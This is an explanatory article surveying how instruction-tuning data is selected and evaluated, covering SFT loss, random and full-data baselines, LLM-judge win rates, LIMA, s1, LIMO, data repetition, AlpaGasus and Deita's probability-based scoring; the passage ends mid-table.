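# What makes good instruction-tuning data, and whether quality filters still help on synthetic data

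## What is instruction-tuning data, and how can one tell whether it is good?

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks, since a question in a document may be followed by another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is further training to correct this. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, and train the model to produce the response when given the instruction.

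People write some of these pairs by hand. Other collections, such as FLAN, recast older datasets for tasks like classification as instructions. A great many pairs now come from language models, and researchers call these synthetic data. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Alpaca, which recurs throughout this literature and consists of 52,002 pairs written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca-GPT4 is a later version with responses by the stronger GPT-4. Developers can cheaply generate far more synthetic pairs than they want to train on. Interest in choosing among them grew after LIMA, a 2023 project that trained an assistant on about a thousand carefully chosen pairs.

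Papers on this subject often describe their goal as "alignment". The word mostly means getting a model to follow instructions helpfully. Wang and colleagues write of aligning models with human instructions, as do Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*. Work on data selection has mostly left aside the further aim of shaping a model's values. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of the field by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), reports that most selection methods don't account for bias in the data, even though instruction-tuned models tend to show more bias than pretrained ones.

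### One pair and its loss

*"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) includes two pairs from FLAN that show how much instruction data can vary. In one, the instruction is "Write a positive Yelp review" and the response is a full review. In the other, the instruction contains a long review and asks for its sentiment, and the response is the single word "positive".

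Training scores the model on the response alone. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log P\left(r_{ij} \mid p_i, r_{i1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_i |r_i|}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$ (the instruction plus any input), $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of its response, and $|r_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The model assigns each response token a probability, given the prompt and the response so far, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The exponential of the average loss is the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's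 predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The prompt's tokens supply context but add nothing to the sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to answer the user's question and doesn't need to learn to predict it. Every response token counts equally, so a 200-token review weighs two hundred times as much as a one-token label. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) reports that in raw Alpaca the average response has about 65 tokens and the average prompt about 20, while responses in a cleaned version of the dataset average 163. This matters for data selection because two sets with the same number of pairs can hold very different amounts of training signal.

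The convention of leaving the prompt out of the loss may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with various weights on prompt and response tokens, and the standard weighting never gave the best average score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights improved on it by 6.55% on average, though this somewhat overstates the gain because they were picked from 35 settings using the same benchmarks that measure it. Work on data selection generally keeps the standard loss, which at least holds the loss constant across the datasets being compared.

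### Pools, budgets and two baselines

Qin and colleagues write the selection problem as $S_b = \pi(S, b, q)$. $S$ is the pool of available pairs, the budget $b$ is the number of pairs the developer may train on, $q$ is a function that scores each pair, and $\pi$ is the rule that uses the scores to choose a subset $S_b$. The simplest rule keeps the $b$ highest-scoring pairs. Another samples pairs with probability proportional to their scores. Any rule that keeps some pairs and drops the rest is a filter.

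Selection budgets are often tiny. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps roughly 1,350 pairs, or 0.5% of a pool of about 270,000 from four sources. Some researchers count the budget in tokens instead of pairs, since the number of tokens determines how much compute training takes.

To test a filter, one trains a model (the student) on the subset the filter selects and compares the result with a baseline. The full-data baseline is the same student trained on the whole pool, and the random baseline is the same student trained on a random sample as large as the subset. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) averages the random baseline over three samples, training one model on each. Averaging is useful because scores vary between samples. Xia and colleagues drew five random samples of 10,000 pairs from a pool of a million and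 trained Qwen2-7B on each, and the average benchmark scores ranged from 57.0 to 59.3. If a filter beats a single random sample by a point or two, that sample may just have been a poor one.

Many papers lead with the more striking claim that a filtered subset beats the full pool. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) trained students on 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 and 10% of WizardLM, another synthetic pool. Their own filter and four earlier ones all beat the full pool according to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. But they didn't compare the filters with a randomly chosen 10%, so it's unclear whether the filters chose well or any 10% would have done as well.

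Some results from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, show that the second possibility should be taken seriously. They used several filters to select 10,000 of the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca-GPT4. One of the filters, SelectIT, uses language models' own ratings of the pairs and gives more credit to confident ratings. Each score below is an average across reasoning, knowledge and coding tests over five training runs.

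| Student | Full pool | Random 10,000 | SelectIT's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.02 | 66.76 | 65.52 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.15 | 46.06 | 45.36 |

With the Qwen student, SelectIT scores a point and a half higher than training on the full pool, but more than a point lower than random selection. Someone who saw only the first comparison would credit the filter with a gain that came from training on less data.

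Less data may have helped because it meant less training. Li and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) in every condition, so the full-data student went through about five times as many examples. The makers of both students had already instruction-tuned them, and long extra training on Alpaca-GPT4 may weaken abilities they started with. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits what *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found on other data. Past about two epochs, general instruction-following got worse while the judged quality of task answers did not improve.

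The full pool is not always so easy to beat. It scores slightly higher than the random sample for the LLaMA student in the table, and Xia and colleagues found that it beat all twenty of their random samples of 10,000 in experiments on two far larger pools. A random sample can also do very badly. Han and Huang ran a smaller experiment on medical data, this time with a random baseline, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30% of the pool. On MedQA, a test of medical questions, the full pool scored 44.2, their selection 46.0 and the random sample 29.5. The selection's gain of less than two points over the full pool would have been weak evidence by itself, but the random sample's low score makes it convincing. Comparing a selection with the full pool mixes the effect of how much data the student gets with the effect of which data it gets, and only a comparison with a random sample of the same size separates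 them.

### What "quality" may mean

Filters are usually meant to select "high-quality" pairs, but quality covers several properties, and a pair can have some without the others. The most obvious is correctness. Huerta-Enochian and Ko list the faults that volunteers have been repairing in Alpaca, which include wrong answers, empty outputs, nonsensical instructions and requests for images that a text model cannot draw. A correct answer can still be unhelpful. The one-word answer "positive" may be correct, but it gives a student model little practice in writing useful responses. Qin and colleagues grade the two halves of a pair separately, expecting an instruction to be clear and explicit and a response to be correct, coherent and relevant. It matters which half a filter evaluates, because a flawed answer to a good question is easier to repair than a pointless question.

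Difficulty depends on both the pair and the model. Researchers commonly estimate it from the model's loss or perplexity on the response, on the theory that a model has most to learn from responses it predicts badly. *D3* (2025) points out that many sentences have several good continuations, so the loss on an easy response can be high merely because the model would have phrased it differently.

Good data should also fit the model being trained, since a pair that teaches a weak model something may teach a strong one little. Qin and colleagues include this fit in what they call importance, which depends on the difficulty of the pair, the ability of the model and the size of the set. It is unclear how much fit matters in practice. When Li and colleagues selected data with one model and trained another on it, their own filter lost less than a point whichever model did the selecting, although they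 tried only two models of similar size.

Unlike the other qualities, diversity is a property of a whole set of pairs. Ten thousand copies of one flawless pair would all be correct, but they would make a nearly useless training set. A filter that grades pairs one at a time cannot detect the repetition. Many methods therefore add a separate step, such as sorting the instructions into clusters and taking the best pairs from each, or skipping a candidate that is too close to one already in the subset. Closeness usually means distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers.

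These properties do not reliably select the same pairs. Han and Huang ranked the pairs in Alpaca-GPT4 by difficulty, and also by how much each pair helped a model with related tasks when included in the prompt as a worked example. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10.1% of their pairs, about the same as the 10% expected by chance.

Necula and colleagues call the term underspecified and propose defining it by outcome, so that data are better if a model trained on them does better under a fixed budget. To test a candidate measure of quality, they sort the pairs by it, cut the list into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and train a separate model on each third. The measure is good if the top third produces the best model. Most experiments in the field use this definition, explicitly or not. Under it, the quality of the same pairs can vary with the model and the budget.

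It also leaves open what "does better" means. Necula and colleagues used both perplexity on held-out pairs and an LLM judge's grades for the students' answers. Perplexity separated the thirds fairly cleanly, but the judge's grades overlapped heavily, as one might expect with 100 test answers and one training run per third. Perplexity and the corresponding loss are quick to compute and precise, but they are proxies for answer quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower held-out loss went with answers that were judged better when the model, dataset and training recipe were fixed, but that the relation did not carry over between model families. Data selection changes the training set by design, so researchers mostly prefer to score the student's answers directly.

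### How researchers score students

The most common score for open-ended requests is a win rate from an LLM judge. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The student and a fixed reference model both answer each one, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the student's answer. Selection papers often use a variant with the full-data model as the reference. They subtract losses from wins, divide by the number of instructions and add one, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses. Han and Huang's filter scored 1.215 on Alpaca-GPT4 with a Llama student, so its wins exceeded its losses by 21.5% of the instructions, though the score doesn't measure how much better its answers were.

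Win rates measure the judge's preferences, and judges prefer long answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length difference to zero. When they told one GPT-4 model to be detailed instead of concise, its ordinary win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

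MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, and a judge model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Answers that stay useful when the user follows up score higher. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong judge models agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other.

IFEval doesn't use a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts containing instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The score depends only on whether the response follows these instructions literally. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check the name.

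Task accuracy is the share of right answers on tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). It depends on knowledge and reasoning, much of which the model learned in pretraining, so instruction tuning barely changes scores on some of these tests. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on a million pairs, the model's strict IFEval score rose from 19.4 to 46.4, while its MMLU score slipped from 65.3 to 63.9.

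Wang and colleagues complain that the field has no uniform standard of evaluation, and the choice of measure can change which model comes out ahead. Han and Huang's student model trained on a tenth of WizardLM clearly beat the full-data model in head-to-head judging, with a score of 1.169. On AlpacaEval the two were nearly level, at 6.11% against 6.02%. With length control, the full-data model won by 14.75% to 13.13%.

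## Are a thousand carefully chosen examples enough?

By early 2023, developers were tuning models on tens of thousands of pairs, and sometimes millions. That May, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *LIMA* that they had made a competitive assistant with exactly 1,000. LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment" and refers to both the dataset and the model.

### The thousand examples

Three quarters of the pairs came from community websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, half of them from technical forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 story prompts with replies from Reddit. The team wrote another 200 pairs themselves. The last 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of older language tasks such as summarization.

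The team used simple rules to choose some of the examples. For Stack Exchange, they looked for high-scoring questions and took the top answer if its score was at least 10. They then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They chose the Reddit pairs by hand, because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. They wanted varied prompts but responses in one style, that of a helpful assistant.

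LIMA's thousand pairs contain roughly 685,000 response tokens, with responses averaging about 525 tokens for Stack Exchange and 1,811 for wikiHow. Raw Alpaca has 52 times as many pairs but only about five times as many response tokens, because its responses average about 65 tokens. The loss weighs every response token equally, so wikiHow's 200 articles supply about half of LIMA's training signal.

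The team trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, for 15 epochs. They kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between the 5th and 10th epochs, chosen by looking at its answers to 50 held-out prompts. They couldn't rely on perplexity, because it rose on held-out data while the answers were improving.

### LIMA against the chatbots of 2023

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to each of 300 test prompts with another system's, and said which was better or that neither was significantly better. In the table, DaVinci003 is the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's pairs. For Alpaca 65B, the team tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on those 52,000 pairs. The shares come from *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical forum post.

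| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

According to the abstract, LIMA's answers were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure includes ties, and GPT-4 won more than three times as often as LIMA did. The forum critic also objected that the team ran no standard benchmarks. The team did test LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, and it answered 80% of them safely, but they didn't test the other systems on those prompts, so it's hard to know whether 80% is good.

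These are fair complaints about the claim that LIMA competes with the best products of its day, but they matter less for data selection. The useful comparison there is with Alpaca 65B, because both models started from the same pretrained LLaMA. LIMA was trained on about a fiftieth as many pairs and won twice as often as it lost. But the training sets differ in much more than size, since people wrote nearly all of LIMA's responses, a model wrote Alpaca's, and LIMA's are several times longer.

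In some smaller experiments, the team varied one factor at a time. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different training sets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on up to sixteen times as many filtered Stack Exchange pairs did not improve the grades. More varied prompts did seem to help. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange pairs led to significantly better grades than training on 2,000 wikiHow pairs, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The team acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

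Adding a few examples of a new format could make a large difference. LIMA's 1,000 training pairs include no conversations, and when the team chatted with the model, they rated 45.2% of its replies excellent and counted 15 failures in 42 turns. After they retrained it with 30 dialogues added, 76.1% of its replies were excellent, and it failed once in 46 turns.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

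Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, and if a model can pick up a format from few examples, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune it. The dialogue experiment is some evidence for the second condition.

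Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the claim about format by comparing a tuned model with its pretrained version token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the pretrained Llama-2-7b the same text up to each position and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. The pretrained model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Where the models differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried an answer's facts mostly came where the models agreed.

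This fits the hypothesis, but the percentages probably understate how much tuning changes the model's answers. The pretrained model was continuing text that the tuned model had already begun, and a different word near the start can lead to a very different answer. For example, a model that begins with "sorry" is likely to refuse. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences in the early tokens.

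If tuning mostly teaches format, it might be enough to show a pretrained model the format in its prompt. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL. Its fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens describes a helpful assistant and gives three example answers in a consistent style, which typically restate the question, go through numbered points and end with a summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including clarity, factuality and engagement. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the 4.47 of its tuned version. Two stronger pretrained models, Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b, scored 4.63 and 4.74 with URIAL, higher than their tuned versions (4.44 and 4.67).

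The choice of examples hardly mattered in the one test of it, where Mistral-7b scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples and 4.63 with the original set. On mathematics and coding, the open models lagged well behind OpenAI's with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues expect that tuning may still be necessary for such tasks. Prompting works well when grades reward presentation, but there is less evidence that it works well elsewhere.

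Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) support the claim about knowledge in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned LLaMA and GPT-2 models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the tuned model up to 81%. But the tuned models did not improve on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 17 to 10 after tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31.

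Tuning on a stronger model's answers thus passed on very little of its general knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts. But the same finding makes LIMA's main evidence less convincing. If crowd workers can mistake a confident style for a good answer, they may have preferred LIMA to Alpaca 65B largely because of its style.

The one exception came when Gudibande and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 6,000 synthetic questions modeled on Natural Questions, and its score rose from 17 to 22. They take this to show that imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task is feasible. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from new knowledge, since the benchmark requires an exact match and the model may just have learned to answer in a few words.

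Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, sorted factual training questions by how often the pretrained model already got them right, then tuned LLaMA models on samples of different sizes from each group. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower with 1,920. After 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B averaged 57.5% when trained on facts it originally got right between a quarter and half of the time, and 45.5% when trained on facts it never got right. For factual questions, tuning seems to help a model retrieve what it already knows, and a few hundred examples are enough for that.

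### A thousand examples for reasoning

Mathematical reasoning looks like a harder case for the hypothesis, since solving a competition problem takes more than good presentation. In early 2025 two teams tried the LIMA approach on it, using training responses that contained reasoning traces, the long working that a model writes out before it answers.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed failed and badly formatted items, then dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring long traces, until they had 1,000. They included 384 questions from datasets they trusted without applying this filtering. They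 did not require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the selected responses correct.

Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The table compares the resulting model with other 32-billion-parameter models. AIME 2024 has 30 competition math problems, MATH500 has 500 easier ones, and GPQA Diamond has PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Reasoning examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
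|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1 distillation | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The better-known figure for s1 on AIME 2024, 56.7%, includes budget forcing, which keeps the model working on a problem by blocking its attempts to stop and inserting the word "Wait". Budget forcing changes how the model runs and is separate from the training data.

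On AIME, training on 1,000 examples gave about half the improvement that training on 800,000 did. The share was a little more than half on GPQA and more than 80% on MATH500. The larger set was clearly better on the hardest problems, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match it. These models also differ in more than the number of examples. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B both trained on 17,000 examples, but their AIME scores are 20 points apart, perhaps because one had a better teacher. The s1 team later replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes, and they call the resulting model, s1.1, better than the original.

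Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected even more severely and kept 817 problems from tens of millions. They first discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest they kept those that even DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models usually failed to solve, then balanced the remaining problems across topics. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples. But 6.5% is far below what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored without any reasoning data, so the earlier model was a weak baseline. The two training sets also differ in the kind of solution they contain, as well as in size.

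LIMO extends LIMA's argument to reasoning. It hypothesizes that a few examples suffice if the model already has the relevant knowledge, the examples demonstrate long, careful reasoning, and the model has room to reason that way when it answers. On this view, thinking at length is closer to a format than to a new ability.

Developers have not adopted a thousand examples as a standard. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model, used more than two million in supervised fine-tuning, and the OpenThoughts project has measured how scores change as a reasoning dataset grows.

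### Many examples once, or a few many times

LIMA, s1 and LIMO all trained on their small datasets for several epochs: 15 for LIMA and LIMO, and 5 for s1. Developers with very large datasets often make only one or two passes. When a small dataset does surprisingly well, the reason may be this repetition rather than how the examples were chosen.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the two by fixing the number of updates, the small adjustments that training makes to a model's weights. They updated after every example, so the number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs. They drew random samples of 200 to 51,200 examples, each a reasoning trace and answer, from the Olmo 3 training set. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for three pretrained models,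 with 51,200 updates in every row.

| Examples × epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repetition more than doubled the scores of all three models. If anything, the design favored the large set, since Kopiczko and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each update) on the single-pass run. But scores stopped rising once a model could predict nearly every token of its training data, and after that the smallest model got much worse.

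Much of the gain came from the model learning to stop and give an answer, which is a matter of format. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished only 244 of 792 attempts within the length limit after a single pass through 51,200 examples, and 43% of the finished answers were right. After 16 passes through 3,200 examples, it finished 781, and 41% were right. The model may also have become better at reasoning, since the attempts it finished after one pass could have been the easier ones.

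More data can still help. With the number of epochs fixed at 16, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1 to 35.5 when the teacher was Qwen3-8B, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 when the teacher was the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. Repetition doesn't always help. O'Neill and colleagues found that general instruction-following got worse after about two epochs on other data.

### How much did the choosing matter?

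Kopiczko and colleagues got their gains from random samples, so a small set can work well without careful selection. They also found that traces ending in wrong answers trained Olmo3-7B about as well as traces ending in right ones, possibly because the wrong ones came from harder problems. Muennighoff and colleagues, however, report that selection mattered a great deal. They compared s1, the model trained on their selected examples, with models trained on three other sets of 1,000, one picked at random, one for the longest traces and one only for diversity. On average, those models scored around 30% lower on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 was not substantially better than training on their selection. But the test has only 30 problems, and s1 solved 15 of them without budget forcing, so a score 30% lower means only four or five fewer right answers, which could be luck.

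*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), cites one study in which trace length mattered more than difficulty and another in which very short and very long traces both did worse than those in between. The poor result for the longest traces, if it holds up, would count against length as the explanation for why hard problems make good training data.

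LIMA includes one test of its filtering rules, in which Zhou and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange pairs and, separately, on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The model tuned on filtered pairs scored half a point higher on a six-point scale. But the rules exclude answers under 1,200 characters, so the filtered set probably held more text, and ChatGPT, which did the grading, may have preferred the longer answers that this set taught the model to write. Some of the rules also depend on human votes, which synthetic pairs don't have.

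LIMA is good evidence that a small curated set, repeated several times in training, can teach a strong pretrained model the style and format of an assistant. It is not evidence for any particular way of finding such a set automatically, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare automatic filters. Later projects such as AlpaGasus and Deita set out to replace human judgment with a score.

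## How do judge models and trained scorers pick good examples?

LIMA's team chose their pairs with simple rules and a lot of reading. Two months later, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade examples instead of relying on human readers. The examples came from Alpaca and were all written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so one of the first automatic filters for instruction data was a filter on synthetic data.

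### One grade per pair

Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT each instruction, any input that came with it, and the response, and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5 and then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 of 52,002 pairs (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA on these pairs with the same script that had produced the original Alpaca model. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 14 minutes instead of 80.

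GPT-4 compared this student with one trained on the full pool by scoring both students' answers to 730 test instructions from four collections. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, since judges tend to favor one position. The filtered student did better on all four collections, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter students on 160 of the instructions. By majority vote, they preferred the filtered student on 63 and the full-data student on 33, and had no preference on the other 64.

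Chen and colleagues also trained students on random samples of 9,229 pairs, and GPT-4 clearly preferred the students trained on filtered data. The difference in task accuracy was much smaller. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter students. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reading comprehension that requires some arithmetic.

| Test | Random 9,229 | Filtered 9,229 | Full 52,002 |
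|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 |
| DROP | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 |
| HumanEval | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| MMLU | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |

The filter beat the random sample on every test, but by only one problem out of 164 on HumanEval. The full pool did best on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter students showed the same pattern.

The preference for filtered data mostly held with other pools and another judge. ChatGPT kept 2,996 of the 15,000 pairs in Dolly, which Databricks employees wrote by hand, and GPT-4 preferred the student trained on them to one trained on all of Dolly. When Claude 2 replaced ChatGPT as the judge for Alpaca, it kept about 8,000 pairs, and the student trained on them beat the full-data student on three of the four test collections. ChatGPT kept 13,721 pairs from Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses a stronger model had written. The student trained on those pairs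 was clearly better than one trained on a random sample, but only roughly level with one trained on the full pool.

### Coarse grades

ChatGPT graded in steps of half a point. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0, the subset grew from 9,000 pairs to 39,000, so about 30,000 pairs, more than half of Alpaca, had a grade of exactly 4.0. The grades can't be used to pick the best 5,000 of them. A student trained on the 39,000 pairs beat one trained on all of Alpaca on two test collections and did no better on the other two. Claude 2's grades were coarser, in whole points.

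The examples Chen and colleagues published also suggest that ChatGPT graded more than accuracy. A response comparing commercial and investment banks got 4.0, below the 4.5 cutoff, mostly because it could have included more detail. A correct answer in Dolly about the date of tax day in the United States lost a point because it didn't mention that weekends and holidays can move the deadline. ChatGPT also misread a response. Asked whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, text-davinci-003 had written "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave this 2.0 for calling the banana an animal. An empty response to a request for a company logo also got 2.0. Grading mistakes matter most near 4.5, where they affect which pairs the student model trains on, because the filter drops pairs at the bottom of the scale anyway.

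A stricter threshold doesn't remove every bad pair either. *DKL* (2026), a paper on teaching new knowledge to tuned models, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, but the other 29% were rated 10 and kept.

A threshold can also change the mix of tasks. Alpaca has 718 pairs that mention a common programming language, and only 85 of them passed the filter based on ChatGPT's grades. Chen and colleagues think this is why their 7-billion-parameter student showed no advantage in coding. But even if the filter had dropped coding pairs at its average rate, only about 127 would have remained. Any small subset of Alpaca will contain little code unless the selection rule sets a quota for it.

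### Deita: ranking rewritten pairs

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, December 2023) addressed both the coarse grades and the expense of asking ChatGPT about every pair. Its method, Deita, gives each pair one score for the complexity of the instruction and another for the quality of the response.

Deita relies on ranking instructions side by side, because ChatGPT can barely tell their complexity apart when it grades them one at a time. One example in the Deita paper is a request for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals, followed by three increasingly elaborate rewrites. When ChatGPT graded the four versions separately for complexity, it gave them 8, 8, 7 and 8 out of 10. When it ranked them side by side, they got 1, 2, 4 and 6.

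It starts from 2,000 pairs drawn at random from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction into a harder one, for example by adding a constraint, replacing a general concept with a specific one, or demanding more steps of reasoning. It does this five times in a row, so each instruction ends up in six versions. ChatGPT then sees all six in one prompt, ranks them and scores them. The 2,000 seeds yield 12,000 scored instructions, and a small model, LLaMA-1 7B, learns to predict the score from the instruction alone. (hkust-nlp's *Model Card for Deita Complexity Scorer* gives a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA as the base of the published scorer.)

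The procedure for quality is the same, except that ChatGPT rewrites the response to make each version more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed than the last. A second scorer learns to predict the resulting grades from both the instruction and the response. The two scorers can then grade a pool of any size without further calls to ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues applied the scorers to about 300,000 pairs, with 143,000 from WizardLM, 105,000 from UltraChat (synthetic dialogues), and 58,000 from ShareGPT (conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared). Language models wrote all of this text except what the users typed in ShareGPT.

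In one published example, the rewritten responses score higher but may be no more accurate. The instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement, and the first response gives a title that begins "A Matter Of Resistance". Later versions drop those words from the title and add several sentences praising the book, and the scores rise from 2 to 5. At most one of the two titles can be right, and no version adds evidence that the book exists. A scorer trained on such cases learns to rate fuller answers higher.

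### From token probabilities to a decision

Even a scorer that has learned finer distinctions still has to output a number, and if it simply printed a whole number from 1 to 6, thousands of pairs would tie. Deita avoids this by using the scorer's uncertainty. The code in the model card ends the scorer's prompt where the score should come next, and reads the value $z_k$ that the model assigns to each of the tokens "1" to "6" as the next token. It turns these six values into probabilities and takes the expected score:

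$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{6} k \cdot \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}$$

The quality score $q$ comes from the same calculation, as a code example by the GitHub user vwxyzjn (2024) shows. Suppose two pairs, A and B, have responses of equal quality but different instructions, and the scorers produce these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | Expected score |
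|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.93 |
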